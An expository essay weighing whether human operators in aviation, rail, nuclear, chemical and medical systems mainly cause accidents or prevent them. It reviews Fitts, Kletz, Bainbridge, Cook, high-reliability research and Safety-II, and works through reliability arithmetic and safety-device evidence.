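# Human Operators in Automated Systems: Hazard or Source of Resilience?

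## The dispute over operators and the terms it uses

Human operators run or supervise technical systems in use. They include pilots, drivers, plant controllers, clinicians, and on-call software engineers. Investigators in many of these fields find an operator's mistake in most accidents, and engineers and psychologists have disagreed for about a century about how to respond. Some want to design systems that prevent these mistakes, by removing the operator if necessary. Others hold that operators prevent far more accidents than they cause, because they cope with situations that designers did not foresee, and that a system without them would break more easily.

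In 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber published a plan for air taxis, small electric aircraft that would take off vertically and carry passengers across a city. Uber argued that making flying safer requires understanding the root causes of past crashes, and that pilot error is a leading cause of deaths. It concluded that companies wanting "the safest possible operational state" should aim for full autonomy as fast as they can. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) sets out this reasoning and disputes it.

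The NASA team objected that this conclusion assumes what is in dispute, that pilots on balance make flying less safe. Uber based its argument on crash records, which leave out the flights on which a pilot noticed a problem early and no accident followed. Hardly anyone collects data on those flights. Holbrook and colleagues wrote that until someone does, any prediction of how safe autonomous aircraft will be is "incomplete and inherently suspect". They meant this criticism for NASA too, which had signed an agreement with Uber to explore air taxis and whose plans also left out what pilots do on an ordinary day.

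They illustrated the point with a story from the Second World War. Allied planners mapped the bullet holes in returning aircraft and wanted to put armour where the holes clustered. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places without holes, since aircraft hit there had not come home. Airline safety analysts today have the opposite gap, because they lack data on uneventful flights rather than on losses, but the statistical problem is the same. Nobody can learn what difference a pilot makes from a sample of only the flights that went badly.

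This invalidates Uber's inference, but full autonomy might still turn out to be safest. Holbrook and colleagues looked for ways to record what goes right, using interviews with pilots and controllers and data from flight recorders. They thought such records would also help engineers design machines that could do the same protective work, and they did not estimate how many accidents pilots prevent. The pilots' association AOPA noted that Uber's timetable kept people at the controls through the next decade and beyond, though with less training than pilots need now.

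### What the words mean

An *operator* is the person who runs or supervises a system at the time in question. Airline captains and tower controllers are operators. The engineer who designed the autopilot is not, although her mistakes can also kill people. *Automation* is equipment that does work a person did or could do, without moment-to-moment human control, such as an autopilot holding an altitude. *Autonomy*, in the passage of Uber's plan that AOPA quoted, meant the aircraft's ability to make the many adjustments needed to stay on its route without human help.

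*Human error* is an action or omission that someone judges, usually afterwards, to have fallen short of what the person intended or the job required. AeroSafety World's *Personal Qualities Make the 'System' Work* (2009), a review of a book by the psychologist James Reason, gives two clear examples. A pilot who lands with the wheels up has left out a step, and a surgeon who skillfully removes a kidney from the wrong patient has done the right thing to the wrong object. Few people would argue over either. In harder cases the judgment itself is open to dispute, because the person making it knows how things ended and the operator did not.

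An *intervention* is any action an operator takes to handle a fault, threat or disturbance, whether or not an accident would have followed without it. Tower controllers gave Holbrook and colleagues examples such as correcting a pilot who reads an instruction back wrongly, cancelling a take-off clearance and slowing the flow of traffic. Interventions are common. An aviation working group found that crews have to deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights. A *save* is an intervention without which an accident would have happened or been worse. Saves are much rarer, or at least much harder to identify. If a controller had not corrected the wrong read-back, for example, a colleague might have caught it, or there might have been no other aircraft nearby.

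An Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel in flight because of a mistake in calculating its fuel load, and its crew glided it to a disused military airstrip. The crew clearly saved the aircraft, but human error had put it in danger. Anyone sorting events into those that people caused and those that people prevented would have to put this flight in both groups.

*Adaptive capacity* is the ability to act differently when conditions depart from those the design or procedure assumed. When the direction finder failed in a small Cessna, the captain of an Air New Zealand DC-10 improvised a way to guide its pilot to safety. American regulators allow for such adaptation by letting the pilot in command deviate from the flight rules in an emergency that calls for immediate action, as far as the emergency requires. Adapting also depends on what Holbrook and colleagues call "margin of maneuver", the possible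 actions and spare resources that let a system keep adjusting, such as the time, fuel and height a pilot has left.

*Resilience* is the ability of a system as a whole to keep doing its required work through expected and unexpected disturbances by adjusting how it works. An airport is resilient in this sense if it keeps landing aircraft through a day of thunderstorms because controllers reroute arrivals and crews have planned for the wait. Under this definition, either people or machines could make the adjustments, so whether operators are the main source of resilience may depend on the system.

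### From the accident-prone worker to the hero

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks people were of two minds about operators throughout the twentieth century. According to Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, the view that workers were to blame for accidents prevailed before the Second World War. An Oxford psychologist named Vernon studied 50,000 injuries and attributed them mainly to workers' carelessness and inattention. "The human factor" meant physical, mental or moral defects that predisposed certain people to accidents, and employers hoped to identify those people by testing and keep them away from the machines. In the United States, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that workers' unsafe acts caused most industrial accidents.

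The war made this view hard to maintain, because even carefully chosen and trained men struggled to operate aircraft. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis devised cockpit controls that pilots could tell apart by touch. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts that Walter Grether and Paul Fitts followed him, arriving at Wright Field in Ohio in July 1945 to set up a psychology branch. Two years later, Fitts and Richard Jones published a study of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, gathered through interviews and written reports. Practically all the pilots reported making such errors, whatever their experience and skill, which suggests there was no accident-prone minority to screen out.

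According to the newspaper story *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, half of the reported errors were substitutions, in which the pilot used the wrong control, for instance by lowering the wing flaps instead of the landing gear. Fitts and Jones concluded that designers could eliminate a large proportion of "pilot-error" accidents by building equipment to suit human beings, a point the headline left out. Their collection includes only errors that someone was able to report and doesn't count the times pilots used the right control, so it is good evidence of which mistakes a cockpit's design leads pilots to make but weaker evidence of how many crashes a better cockpit would prevent.

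Both camps drew on this work. Researchers who defend operators took from it the idea that operators' errors often start in the design, and engineers took from it the goal of making errors harmless. According to Dekker, by the end of the century experts in many fields had turned to technology that would prevent damage no matter how wrongly a person acted.

After his work on the shape of controls, Fitts turned to how work should be divided between people and machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), he and nine other psychologists advised the board planning American air traffic control on this question. Their comparison of people and machines became known as the Fitts list.

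| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
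| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list gives a rule: automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. Critics reply that people and machines are not interchangeable parts, and that automating one task changes the work left over. de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a rough theory of what gets automated, but they also report that in 1962 Fitts called the attempt to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He saw a paradox in it. If psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to do it as well or better, so the left-hand column mostly lists what psychologists cannot yet explain. By 2011 de Winter and Dodou could name chess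 and, under certain circumstances, face recognition among the things computers did better. The 1951 team had already warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do.

Each side of the dispute can find its best argument in the chapter around the list, which makes the chapter more useful here than the list. Fitts and his co-authors valued human flexibility as insurance against complete breakdown. They noted that automatic telephone exchanges had failed completely when a disaster overloaded them, whereas human switchboard operators would probably have got at least some calls through. This was informed opinion, and they called any general rule drawn from it highly problematical. They also held that people are poor monitors, who grow bored and inattentive when they have little to do, and that safety should not rest mainly on human alertness. Their working principle was that machines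 should monitor people, the reverse of common practice. The foreword to their report called this principle open to question, but the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society now describes the once radical idea as a cornerstone of system design.

James Reason's 2008 book *The Human Contribution* considers both the human as hazard, whose unsafe acts are implicated in most catastrophic breakdowns, and the human as hero, whose adaptations rescue failing systems. Reason was best known for the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when hidden weaknesses in an organisation line up with someone's immediate failure. The model had helped to shift attention from the person at the controls to the surrounding system, and Reason had come to wonder whether that shift had gone too far. According to AeroSafety World, he found explanations based only on persons or only on systems inadequate.

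Reason's evidence for operators as heroes is a set of recoveries, including a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines in volcanic ash and landed safely at Jakarta after the crew restarted them. Because the cases were chosen for their good endings, they don't show how often operators manage such recoveries. The fuel-starved 767 is a weak example even by Reason's own account. Its captain was a skilled glider pilot and its co-pilot had flown from the airstrip where they landed, a combination whose odds Reason put at almost nil. The landing was impressive, but nobody could plan on having that crew. Reason did add that organisations had selected, trained and supported such people.

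### Three questions that sound like one

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating three questions as one: who contributed to past accidents, whether removing the operator would reduce the total number of accidents, and what role people would still have. Investigators can more or less answer the first from their files. In aviation, they find human error in up to 80% of accidents, though the error can be one of several contributing factors.

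Removing the operator could raise or lower the total number of accidents, depending on how many accidents operators prevent and what share of those automation would also prevent. Accident files record neither. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 80 of which would not have occurred without a pilot's error, and its pilots prevent another 500. Engineers then replace the pilots with automation that never makes a pilot's mistakes, has no new faults of its own, and handles 80% of the situations the pilots used to rescue. The 80 accidents disappear, but 100 new ones occur, for a total of 120. If the automation handles 95% of those situations, the total falls to 45. The original human-error figure is 80% in both cases.

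Comparisons between kinds of flying have a similar problem. Small aircraft crash far more often than airliners, usually for reasons that investigators label pilot error. But airliners have human pilots too, so some of the gap in safety must come from what surrounds the pilot. The Air Current's *What a safety debate about self-driving cars means for self-flying aircraft* points out that small-aircraft pilots work in a far less robust system than the one built for airlines. Its example is the January 2020 helicopter flight across Los Angeles that killed Kobe Bryant and eight others, the kind of trip air taxis are meant to make. Their crash record makes small aircraft look like the best place to start removing pilots, but automation put into this weaker system would inherit its weaknesses.

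Removing operators would still leave work for people. Even Fitts's most automatic option, with no operators, kept people in production and maintenance, and his team pointed out that a mistake in calibrating a machine can do the same harm as a mistake in using one. His other options had people monitoring automatic equipment, performing a few critical functions themselves, or staying in charge with better displays and computers. Developers who speak of removing the human usually mean something well short of removing everyone from the system. Wisk, which is developing a self-flying air taxi, claims in *Autonomous Flight* that taking people out of the "direct" work of flying, navigating and communicating makes the system safer. It also wants autonomy so that it can scale and because pilots are in short supply, and these commercial reasons would still apply if the safety argument failed.

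Once these questions are separated, the two sides differ on four points that evidence can help settle. They disagree about what accident statistics measure when they attribute a crash to human error, and about how many accidents operators prevent, since those never appear in the statistics. Defenders of the operator also tend to assume that a person can still step in after a machine has taken over the routine work, which Fitts's team already doubted. Both sides have begun to cite systems that now run without an operator, but they interpret the results differently.

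## The case for engineering out operator error

The view that engineers should design operator error out of a system starts from Fitts and Jones's finding in the 1940s that skilled and experienced pilots still make mistakes. Train drivers do too. In *The economics of railway safety*, Evans (2013) describes errors in tasks like responding to red signals as occurring "rarely but persistently". He points out that any one driver hardly ever misses a red signal, but drivers on a large network meet so many of them that missed signals are fairly common.

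People also tire, lose concentration and differ from one another, and the same person works differently at the start and end of a night shift. An effective design change works at any hour and for everyone who uses the equipment. It also lasts. After an accident, engineers can build the lesson into every aircraft of a type, whereas an airline that relies on training has to teach it again to each new captain. Psychologists who find that simple statistical formulas often predict as well as experts give a similar reason, that a formula treats identical cases identically.

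Supporters of engineering out operator error need to show only that errors keep happening however often managers ask people to be careful, and that equipment can stop many of those errors from doing harm. They often cite accident percentages, such as the 94% of American crashes commonly attributed to drivers, but their argument doesn't depend on these figures.

### Kletz and the hierarchy of controls

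Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who was a manager and then a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued that engineers can't easily change human nature, so they should accept people as they are and remove opportunities for error from the plant or the method of working. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International, he recalled finding a report from the late 1920s in ICI's files. One of the company's first safety officers had read many accident reports, concluded that most accidents were due to human failing, and proposed persuading people to take more care. Kletz thought decades of such persuasion had achieved little.

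Kletz did not think operators were worse than anyone else. Someone, usually a manager, decides what to do, a designer decides how to do it, and an operator does it. All of them can make errors, but the operator comes last and often takes all the blame. Designers usually have time to check their work and correct their slips, but operators often don't. Kletz also objected to "human error" as a category because it lumps together failures that need different remedies.

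| Kind of error | What happens | What Kletz recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | The person knows what to do and means to do it, but it slips their mind | Change the design or method of working, since training cannot prevent it |
| Mistake | The person does not know what to do | Simplify the task if possible, then improve training or instructions |
| Violation | The person knows the rule and decides not to follow it | Make the task easier, and persuade people that the rule is worth following |
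| Mismatch | The task is beyond the person's ability, and perhaps anyone's | Change the design or method of working, or sometimes give the task to someone else |

The case for design is strongest for slips. More training won't help a nurse who knows which line a drug goes into but connects the syringe to the wrong one, but a syringe that doesn't fit the wrong line will stop her. The case is weaker for violations because, as Kletz conceded, breaking a rule can prevent an accident when the rule is wrong. A design that made such a rule impossible to break would cause the accident.

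Safety engineers rank their options in a *hierarchy of controls*. The best option is to remove the hazard, and the next best is to replace it with something less dangerous. Next comes putting a barrier or an automatic device between the hazard and the people it could hurt. Procedures, training and warnings rank lower, and protective clothing comes last. Roughly, the more a measure depends on somebody doing the right thing at the right moment, the lower it ranks. A factory that stores no toxic gas cannot release any, whoever is on shift, whereas a warning sign helps only if someone reads it and acts on it.

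Kletz called the top of this ranking inherently safer design. The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise* (2022) quotes two of his maxims for it: "What you don't have, can't leak" and "People who are not there cannot be killed". The second maxim is about keeping people away from the danger, which does not require removing operators, since a company can move its control room a mile from the plant and still have an operator in it.

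An *interlock*, a mechanical or electronic link that blocks an action unless some condition holds, belongs in the middle of the hierarchy. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open. Railways adopted interlocks early. Evans describes how engineers linked signals to each other and to the points, the movable rails that switch a train between tracks, so that even a tired or distracted signaller cannot set up conflicting routes.

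Engineers can also get the protection wrong, as one of Kletz's own examples shows. In 1984 there was an outcry over a leak of radioactive material into the sea from Sellafield, a British nuclear site. Two official reports attributed it to an operating error, in which staff moved unsuitable material to the tanks that discharge to sea. The plant's owner thought it had guarded against this, because staff could pump the contents of those tanks back to the plant. But the return route ran through part of the ten-inch pipe that led to the sea before it entered a two-inch pipe. At the same pumping rate, liquid moves 25 times more slowly in the wider pipe, so solids settled there, and a later discharge washed them out to sea. Kletz complained that the investigators had looked for culprits and missed a design error that a systematic review would have found. The leak supports his view that design matters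 more than blame, but it also means that a faulty design can fail as consistently as a sound one works.

### The nuclear operator-action rule

Nuclear regulators apply the same thinking to the minutes when an operator is most likely to err. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that if a fault develops quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and keep the plant safe without human help. Designers may not count on anything operators do in roughly the first 30 minutes after the control room learns that a safety system is needed, so they must provide, for example, enough cooling water to last that long without anyone opening a valve. The reasoning is that operators are under stress at the start of an accident and face many alarms before they understand what is happening.

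Suppose analysts expect operators to need 20 minutes to diagnose a fault and 10 more to start a pump. The operators might finish in 30 minutes, but under the rule the analysts must assume that they start work on the pump no earlier than minute 30 and finish no earlier than minute 40. The automatic systems must therefore be able to cope for more than 40 minutes. If the analysts expect the diagnosis to take 45 minutes, they must use 45 minutes instead of 30.

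The 30 minutes is a round number meant to make designers build large enough safety systems. ONR acknowledges that it is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Other bodies set the limit slightly differently. European regulators count from when the fault occurs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes for work out in the plant. In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set times that operators' actions had to meet before a reactor's safety analysis could rely on them. The society replaced it with a new edition in 2019.

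This rule limits what designers may assume but leaves operators free to help. ONR says operators should be able to start a safety system before it starts automatically and to restore one that has failed, but not to switch off one that is responding correctly while the plant still needs it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically because they misread the state of the reactor. Kletz blamed their training, which had not prepared them for what happened.

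ONR applies the 30-minute expectation only to accidents the plant was designed to withstand. For more severe accidents, the plant's owners may claim that operators would act earlier, though ONR tells inspectors to treat such claims with considerable caution. So even a regulator that prefers automatic protection relies on people when an accident exceeds what the plant was designed to withstand.

### Human reliability analysis

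To compare an operator with an automatic device, engineers need to estimate how often each would fail. *Human reliability analysis* provides the estimate for the operator, so that a safety study can include people's errors alongside failures of pumps and valves. Its basic unit is the *human failure event*, a specific error that could make the system less safe (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *InSight-R*). Formal methods have more stages, but the core calculation is fairly simple. The numbers in the example below are illustrative.

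A chemical tank has a control that stops it overfilling. The control fails on average once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. When it fails, an alarm sounds and the operator must close a valve. Safety engineers call each such occasion a *demand*. An analyst lists the operator's tasks: notice the alarm, recognise that it is genuine, and close the right valve. She then gives each task a probability of failure, say 1 in 1,000 for noticing the alarm and 2 in 1,000 for each of the others. Probabilities this small can be added, so the operator's chance of failing on each demand is about 5 in 1,000.

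Next she adjusts for performance influencing factors, which are conditions such as time pressure, task complexity and the quality of the information on the screen. If the alarm is likely to sound at night among several others, she might multiply by four, to get 20 in 1,000. Finally she allows for recovery. If a colleague checks the operator's work and catches half the errors, the chance of failure falls to 10 in 1,000.

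Suppose a tank would overflow once every 10 years unless someone closed a valve, and the operator fails to close it 1 time in 100. With only the operator as protection, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. An interlock that closes the valve automatically and fails 1 time in 1,000 would reduce that to once in 10,000 years. With both in place, the tank would overflow once in a million years, if their failures are unrelated.

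Failures are often related, though. The same broken sensor might feed both the alarm and the interlock. If this shared fault accounts for one in ten of the interlock's failures, and the operator gets no warning in those cases, the tank with both protections overflows about once in 90,000 years. That is still far less often than with either protection alone, but more than ten times as often as the simple multiplication predicts. The colleague's check has a similar weakness if both people are looking at the same misleading screen.

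Xiao and colleagues criticise the method for relying heavily on expert judgment, both to decide which errors to include and to score the conditions. In the tank example, an analyst who doubled the error rate for night work would get 1 in 200, and one who multiplied it by eight would get 1 in 50. The interlock is more reliable in both cases, so this much disagreement does not change the result. The result is more sensitive to the interlock's own figure, which depends on a technician having tested the device and remembered to reconnect it afterwards.

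The method also covers some kinds of human behaviour better than others. According to Xiao and colleagues, current approaches lack a rigorous way to handle errors of commission, in which an operator does something harmful that the task did not call for. They also lack one for helpful actions that nobody planned. The analyst could credit the colleague's check because she knew about it, but she can't assign a probability to a rescue she hasn't thought of.

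### What the devices have achieved

Some of the best evidence for engineering out error comes from electronic stability control in cars. When a car starts to skid or stops following the driver's steering, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power, often without the driver noticing. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) compares fatal crashes in up to three model years before and after the system was added to 59 car models and 54 pickup, van and SUV models. Because raw counts depend on how many vehicles from before and after the change were on the road, it measures them against a control group of crashes that the system could have affected little or not at all, such as those where the vehicle was struck from behind.

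Cars without stability control had 353 fatal crashes that began with a rollover and 1,437 crashes in the control group. Cars with it had 98 and 986, a fall in rollovers of about 60% relative to the control group. For larger vehicles the fall was 74%. Kahane also estimated that fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and the like, fell by 38% for cars and 56% for larger vehicles. He found no significant change in fatal collisions with pedestrians, where the driver has usually not lost control of the car. This supports the method, because pedestrian deaths should also have fallen if the newer cars had simply attracted more careful drivers.

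*Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) extended this work to police-reported crashes of all severities from 2013 to 2015. It estimated that the system cut the risk of a single-vehicle crash starting with a rollover by 47.7%, with a wide uncertainty range of 16% to 67%. About half the vehicles were excluded from the analysis because they had no recorded speed. Webb also reports that the odds fell by 51.6%, but the odds ratio was 0.516, which is a fall of 48.4%. Both studies compared similar vehicles before and after one change, and both found a large effect.

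Train protection takes over more of the driver's job, but only when the driver makes an error. Passing a red signal was the most common immediate cause of fatal train collisions and derailments in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010, accounting for 61 of the 167 whose cause Evans could identify. Full automatic train protection is expensive, and Britain abandoned plans to fit it nationwide. It chose a cheaper system, described in Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*, that stops a train automatically at a red signal and has a speed trap on the approach. According to the magazine RAIL, British drivers passed 293 red signals in 2013/14, up from 250 the year before, yet no such error had led to a fatal accident since the system's introduction in 2003.

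The clean record may be partly luck. The industry's own risk model implied about one fatal accident of this kind every seven years even with the system in place, and at that rate a decade would pass without one about a quarter of the time. However, the wider trend also suggests that the system helped. *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (European Transport Safety Council, 2021) summarises later work in which Evans found that passed signals caused 40% of accidents in the 1990s and 21% in the 2010s. Their share shrank while total accidents fell by about 6% a year, so accidents from passed signals must have fallen faster than the rest. Evans credits train protection, though the evidence is a trend over time and not a comparison of matched lines.

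Preventing these accidents may still cost more than it is worth. In 1995 the British transport secretary told Parliament that the accidents automatic train protection would prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). Evans calls train protection the best-documented case of railways adopting safety measures whose benefits fall well short of their costs.

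Ground-proximity warning systems leave the most to the operator. They are meant to prevent crews from flying a working aircraft into ground they don't realise is there. American regulators required the first version on airliners in 1974. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that it gave little warning of steeply rising terrain because it relied on the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. These accidents fell substantially but did not stop. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people.

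A later version added the ability to look ahead. Potter (2006), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) official, reports in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* that two government studies estimated it could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they analysed. The United States required it on all turbine-powered airliners by March 2005, and as of May 2006 no American-registered aircraft equipped with it had had an accident of this kind. This is weaker evidence than Kahane's. The studies estimated what would have happened in past accidents, and Potter was reporting on the agency's own rule only 14 months after the deadline and did not say how many such accidents would have been expected in that time without the system. The studies' estimates also assume that the crew responds, because the device only sounds an alarm and a pilot has to climb.

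### From a better device to an absent operator

These results justify fitting the devices, but they don't by themselves justify removing the operator. Kahane, Webb and Evans all compared people working with a device to people working without one, and none of them measured the device working alone. Researchers have started to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but those comparisons are a different kind of evidence from studies of drivers given better brakes.

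The tank example shows why one would also need to know how often the operator catches what the interlock misses. Suppose she causes nine out of ten demands, so that removing her cuts them from 0.1 a year to 0.01. With the interlock alone, the tank then overflows once in 100,000 years. If she stays, demands are ten times as frequent, but she catches 99 of every 100 that get past the interlock, assuming her failures are independent of the interlock's. The tank then overflows once in a million years, so she is worth keeping despite the demands she causes.

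The answer changes if she misses half of the demands that get past the interlock, perhaps because she has come to rely on it. The tank then overflows once in 20,000 years with her and once in 100,000 years without her. In general, removing the operator makes the system safer if the share of demands that would remain without her is smaller than the chance that she fails as a backup. Human reliability analysis is used to estimate that chance.

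The example also leaves out demands that the interlock was never designed for. Someone might connect a new pipe that bypasses the valve. The interlock would then fail every time, but an operator might notice the level rising. Supporters of engineering can rightly reply that designers learn from such gaps and close them, as they did when they gave terrain warning the ability to look ahead. But American airlines had to carry the first version in 1974 and the better one did not arrive until the 1990s, so in the meantime crews had to spot the mountains that the equipment missed.

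Kletz himself warned that more complicated systems have more opportunities for equipment failure and human error. In simulator tests of locomotive cab automation sponsored by the Federal Railroad Administration, human errors occurred in three of ten sessions, according to Trains' *FRA study sees issues with locomotive cab automation* (2022). Ten sessions are too few to estimate an error rate, and the article doesn't report how often crews erred without the automation. The researchers recommended more training for engineers, conductors and dispatchers, one of the weaker remedies in the hierarchy of controls.

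## The case that operators keep imperfect systems safe

People who defend operators think every complex system has gaps like the one in the first terrain warnings. Designers and procedure writers can't foresee every combination of bad weather, worn equipment, missing staff and conflicting demands, so operators have to adapt the plan to the day's conditions. Most of this work is too ordinary for anyone to record, and famous rescues such as the airliner landing on the Hudson River are a tiny part of it.

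On this view, people both make and correct errors because they can vary what they do. Reason's *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, describes heart surgery on a newborn baby in which the distracted surgeon left a swab in the sac around the heart. The scrub nurse told the team several times that her count was one short, but the surgeon carried on. After ten minutes she said she would pass him no more instruments, so he had to stop and look. The swab had been pressing on a coronary artery. If the hospital could have made everyone in the room perfectly predictable, it would have prevented both the surgeon's lapse and the nurse's refusal. Reason thinks that managers who allow only behaviour they judged safe in advance undermine "the system's most important safeguards".

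An electronic tag on each swab could have raised the alarm sooner and would be a good improvement, but it would help only with swabs, and someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) used the engineers' own reasoning to argue against them. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, and started from the view of designers who consider operators unreliable and want to remove them from the system.

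The first irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. She had no figures for this because, she wrote, people who had collected them found them hard to interpret and were reluctant to publish. Kletz's example of the badly designed discharge pipe at Sellafield is the kind of error she meant.

The second irony is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves her the tasks he can't think how to automate. In a process plant, normal running may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. The operator then has to handle the least predictable periods, and the designer may have given little thought to the information or practice she needs for them. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An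 operator who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time.

Between emergencies, the operator's job is to check that the automation is working. Bainbridge thought this was close to impossible, because the company installs a computer that does the job better than the operator and then asks the operator to supervise it. If the computer can process more factors and do it faster, the operator can't verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, even though the company automated the job because it found the operator's judgment inadequate.

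Automation can also hide a fault from the operator. If a tank starts to leak, the controller may open the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The level on the operator's screen then looks normal until the valve is fully open, by which time the leak is large.

Operators have to fill in what written procedures omit, because procedures "cannot cover all the possibilities". Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

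Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Her argument is a strong criticism of automating most of a job and leaving the rest to an operator without much thought. But it doesn't show that the operator will do the rest well, and she warned that unused skills deteriorate. An engineer could take her argument as a reason to automate the remaining tasks too.

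### Producers and defenders

Defenders of the operator reply that some flaws will always remain. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argued that systems such as hospitals, transport and power generation always contain many flaws, each too small to cause an accident by itself. He held that eliminating them all would cost too much, and that it is hard to see beforehand how a particular flaw could matter. The flaws also keep changing as equipment and staff change. Complex systems therefore "run as broken systems", and they keep working because they have backups and people make them work.

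Like Reason, Cook thought that accidents happen when several flaws combine. He held that designed safeguards stop most of the sequences that could lead to an accident, and that operators stop most of the rest.

Operators therefore have two roles, to produce and to defend against failure. An anaesthetist has to get through the day's operations and keep each patient safe, and one decision, such as whether to delay a patient whose blood results are late, can affect both. According to Cook, outsiders tend to care about output until there is an accident, then ask why nobody put safety first.

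Cook also distrusted the usual remedies, because new technology that removes frequent, minor failures can introduce rare, severe ones. By the time one occurs, so much else may have changed that nobody connects it with the technology. This is a fair warning about short studies of safety devices, since a few years of data will usually miss a failure that happens once in thirty years. The warning applies less to electronic stability control, because fatal car crashes are common enough to show up in such data.

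Cook's case is weakest on the main point in dispute, because he gave no data for his claim that operators stop most of the sequences that reach them.

### Organisations with unusually good records

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, described reliability as a "dynamic non-event". In *Human error*, Reason explained to doctors in 2000 that it is dynamic because people preserve safety by making timely adjustments, and a non-event because safe outcomes rarely attract attention. For example, a tower controller can adjust traffic throughout her shift and have nothing to report at the end.

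Weick was one of a group of social scientists, mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, who studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They first studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found flight operations at sea so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely and on time. They had expected officers to run the ship strictly by the rules, with constant formal orders, and were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day under a steep formal hierarchy.

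According to Reason, the hierarchy controls such organisations in quiet periods. When the tempo rises or an emergency begins, control passes to the experts on the spot, and it returns to the hierarchy once the pressure eases. Weick and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this into advice for managers. Their principles, listed in the University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected*, include letting the person with the most expertise lead, whatever their rank, and rotating people through different positions so that the organisation has skills to spare.

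This research doesn't recommend letting operators do as they please. In high-reliability organisations, people vary their actions a great deal but share a wary way of thinking. They expect errors, rehearse failures and treat each small mishap as a sign of a wider problem. Developing these habits takes years of training and an employer willing to pay for it.

The researchers chose these organisations partly for their good records, so the studies can't show how many equally flexible organisations have bad records. Strict discipline or good equipment might explain the good records just as well. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies looked at parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the rest.

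An organisation can also lose these habits quickly. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003) gives the example of the submarine Greeneville, which hit a Japanese fishing boat. The sonar operator and a technician did not question their commander's actions, although their jobs required them to.

### Safety-II and the four abilities

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed this idea into a general theory. In the traditional view, which he called *Safety-I*, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, whereas in *Safety-II* it is safe when as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel proposed that things go right partly because people continuously adjust their work to the conditions they find. He therefore distinguished *work-as-imagined*, which procedures describe, from *work-as-done*. When the two differ, a Safety-I manager tries to make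 people comply, while a Safety-II manager first finds out why, because the procedure may need correcting.

Holbrook and colleagues treat the two views as complementary, though the systems engineer Nancy Leveson objects that Safety-I misdescribes what safety engineers do. Holbrook's NASA team searched interviews with 21 airline pilots for the four abilities that Hollnagel says a resilient system needs. The example below combines behaviours that the pilots reported.

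An airliner is descending towards a busy airport behind a slower aircraft. The crew *anticipates* that the published descent won't work at this spacing, and prepares to abandon the landing if the aircraft ahead is slow to leave the runway. The pilots *monitor* nearby aircraft, controllers' instructions to other crews on the shared frequency, and their own workload. They *respond* by slowing down earlier than planned or negotiating a different route with the controller. They *learn* by comparing the situation with earlier flights and telling other crews what they found. The abilities overlap, since these pilots could anticipate the problem only because they had learned from earlier approaches.

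The team then looked for similar adjustments in flight-recorder data. It trained software on 500 flights that were going too fast at 1,000 feet and 500 that were not, to estimate at each moment a flight's chance of being too fast at that height. The team searched flights that had turned out well for moments when the estimate rose and then fell. On one flight, the selected speed was unusually high for that point in the descent. After it was lowered, the aircraft slowed and the estimated risk dropped sharply.

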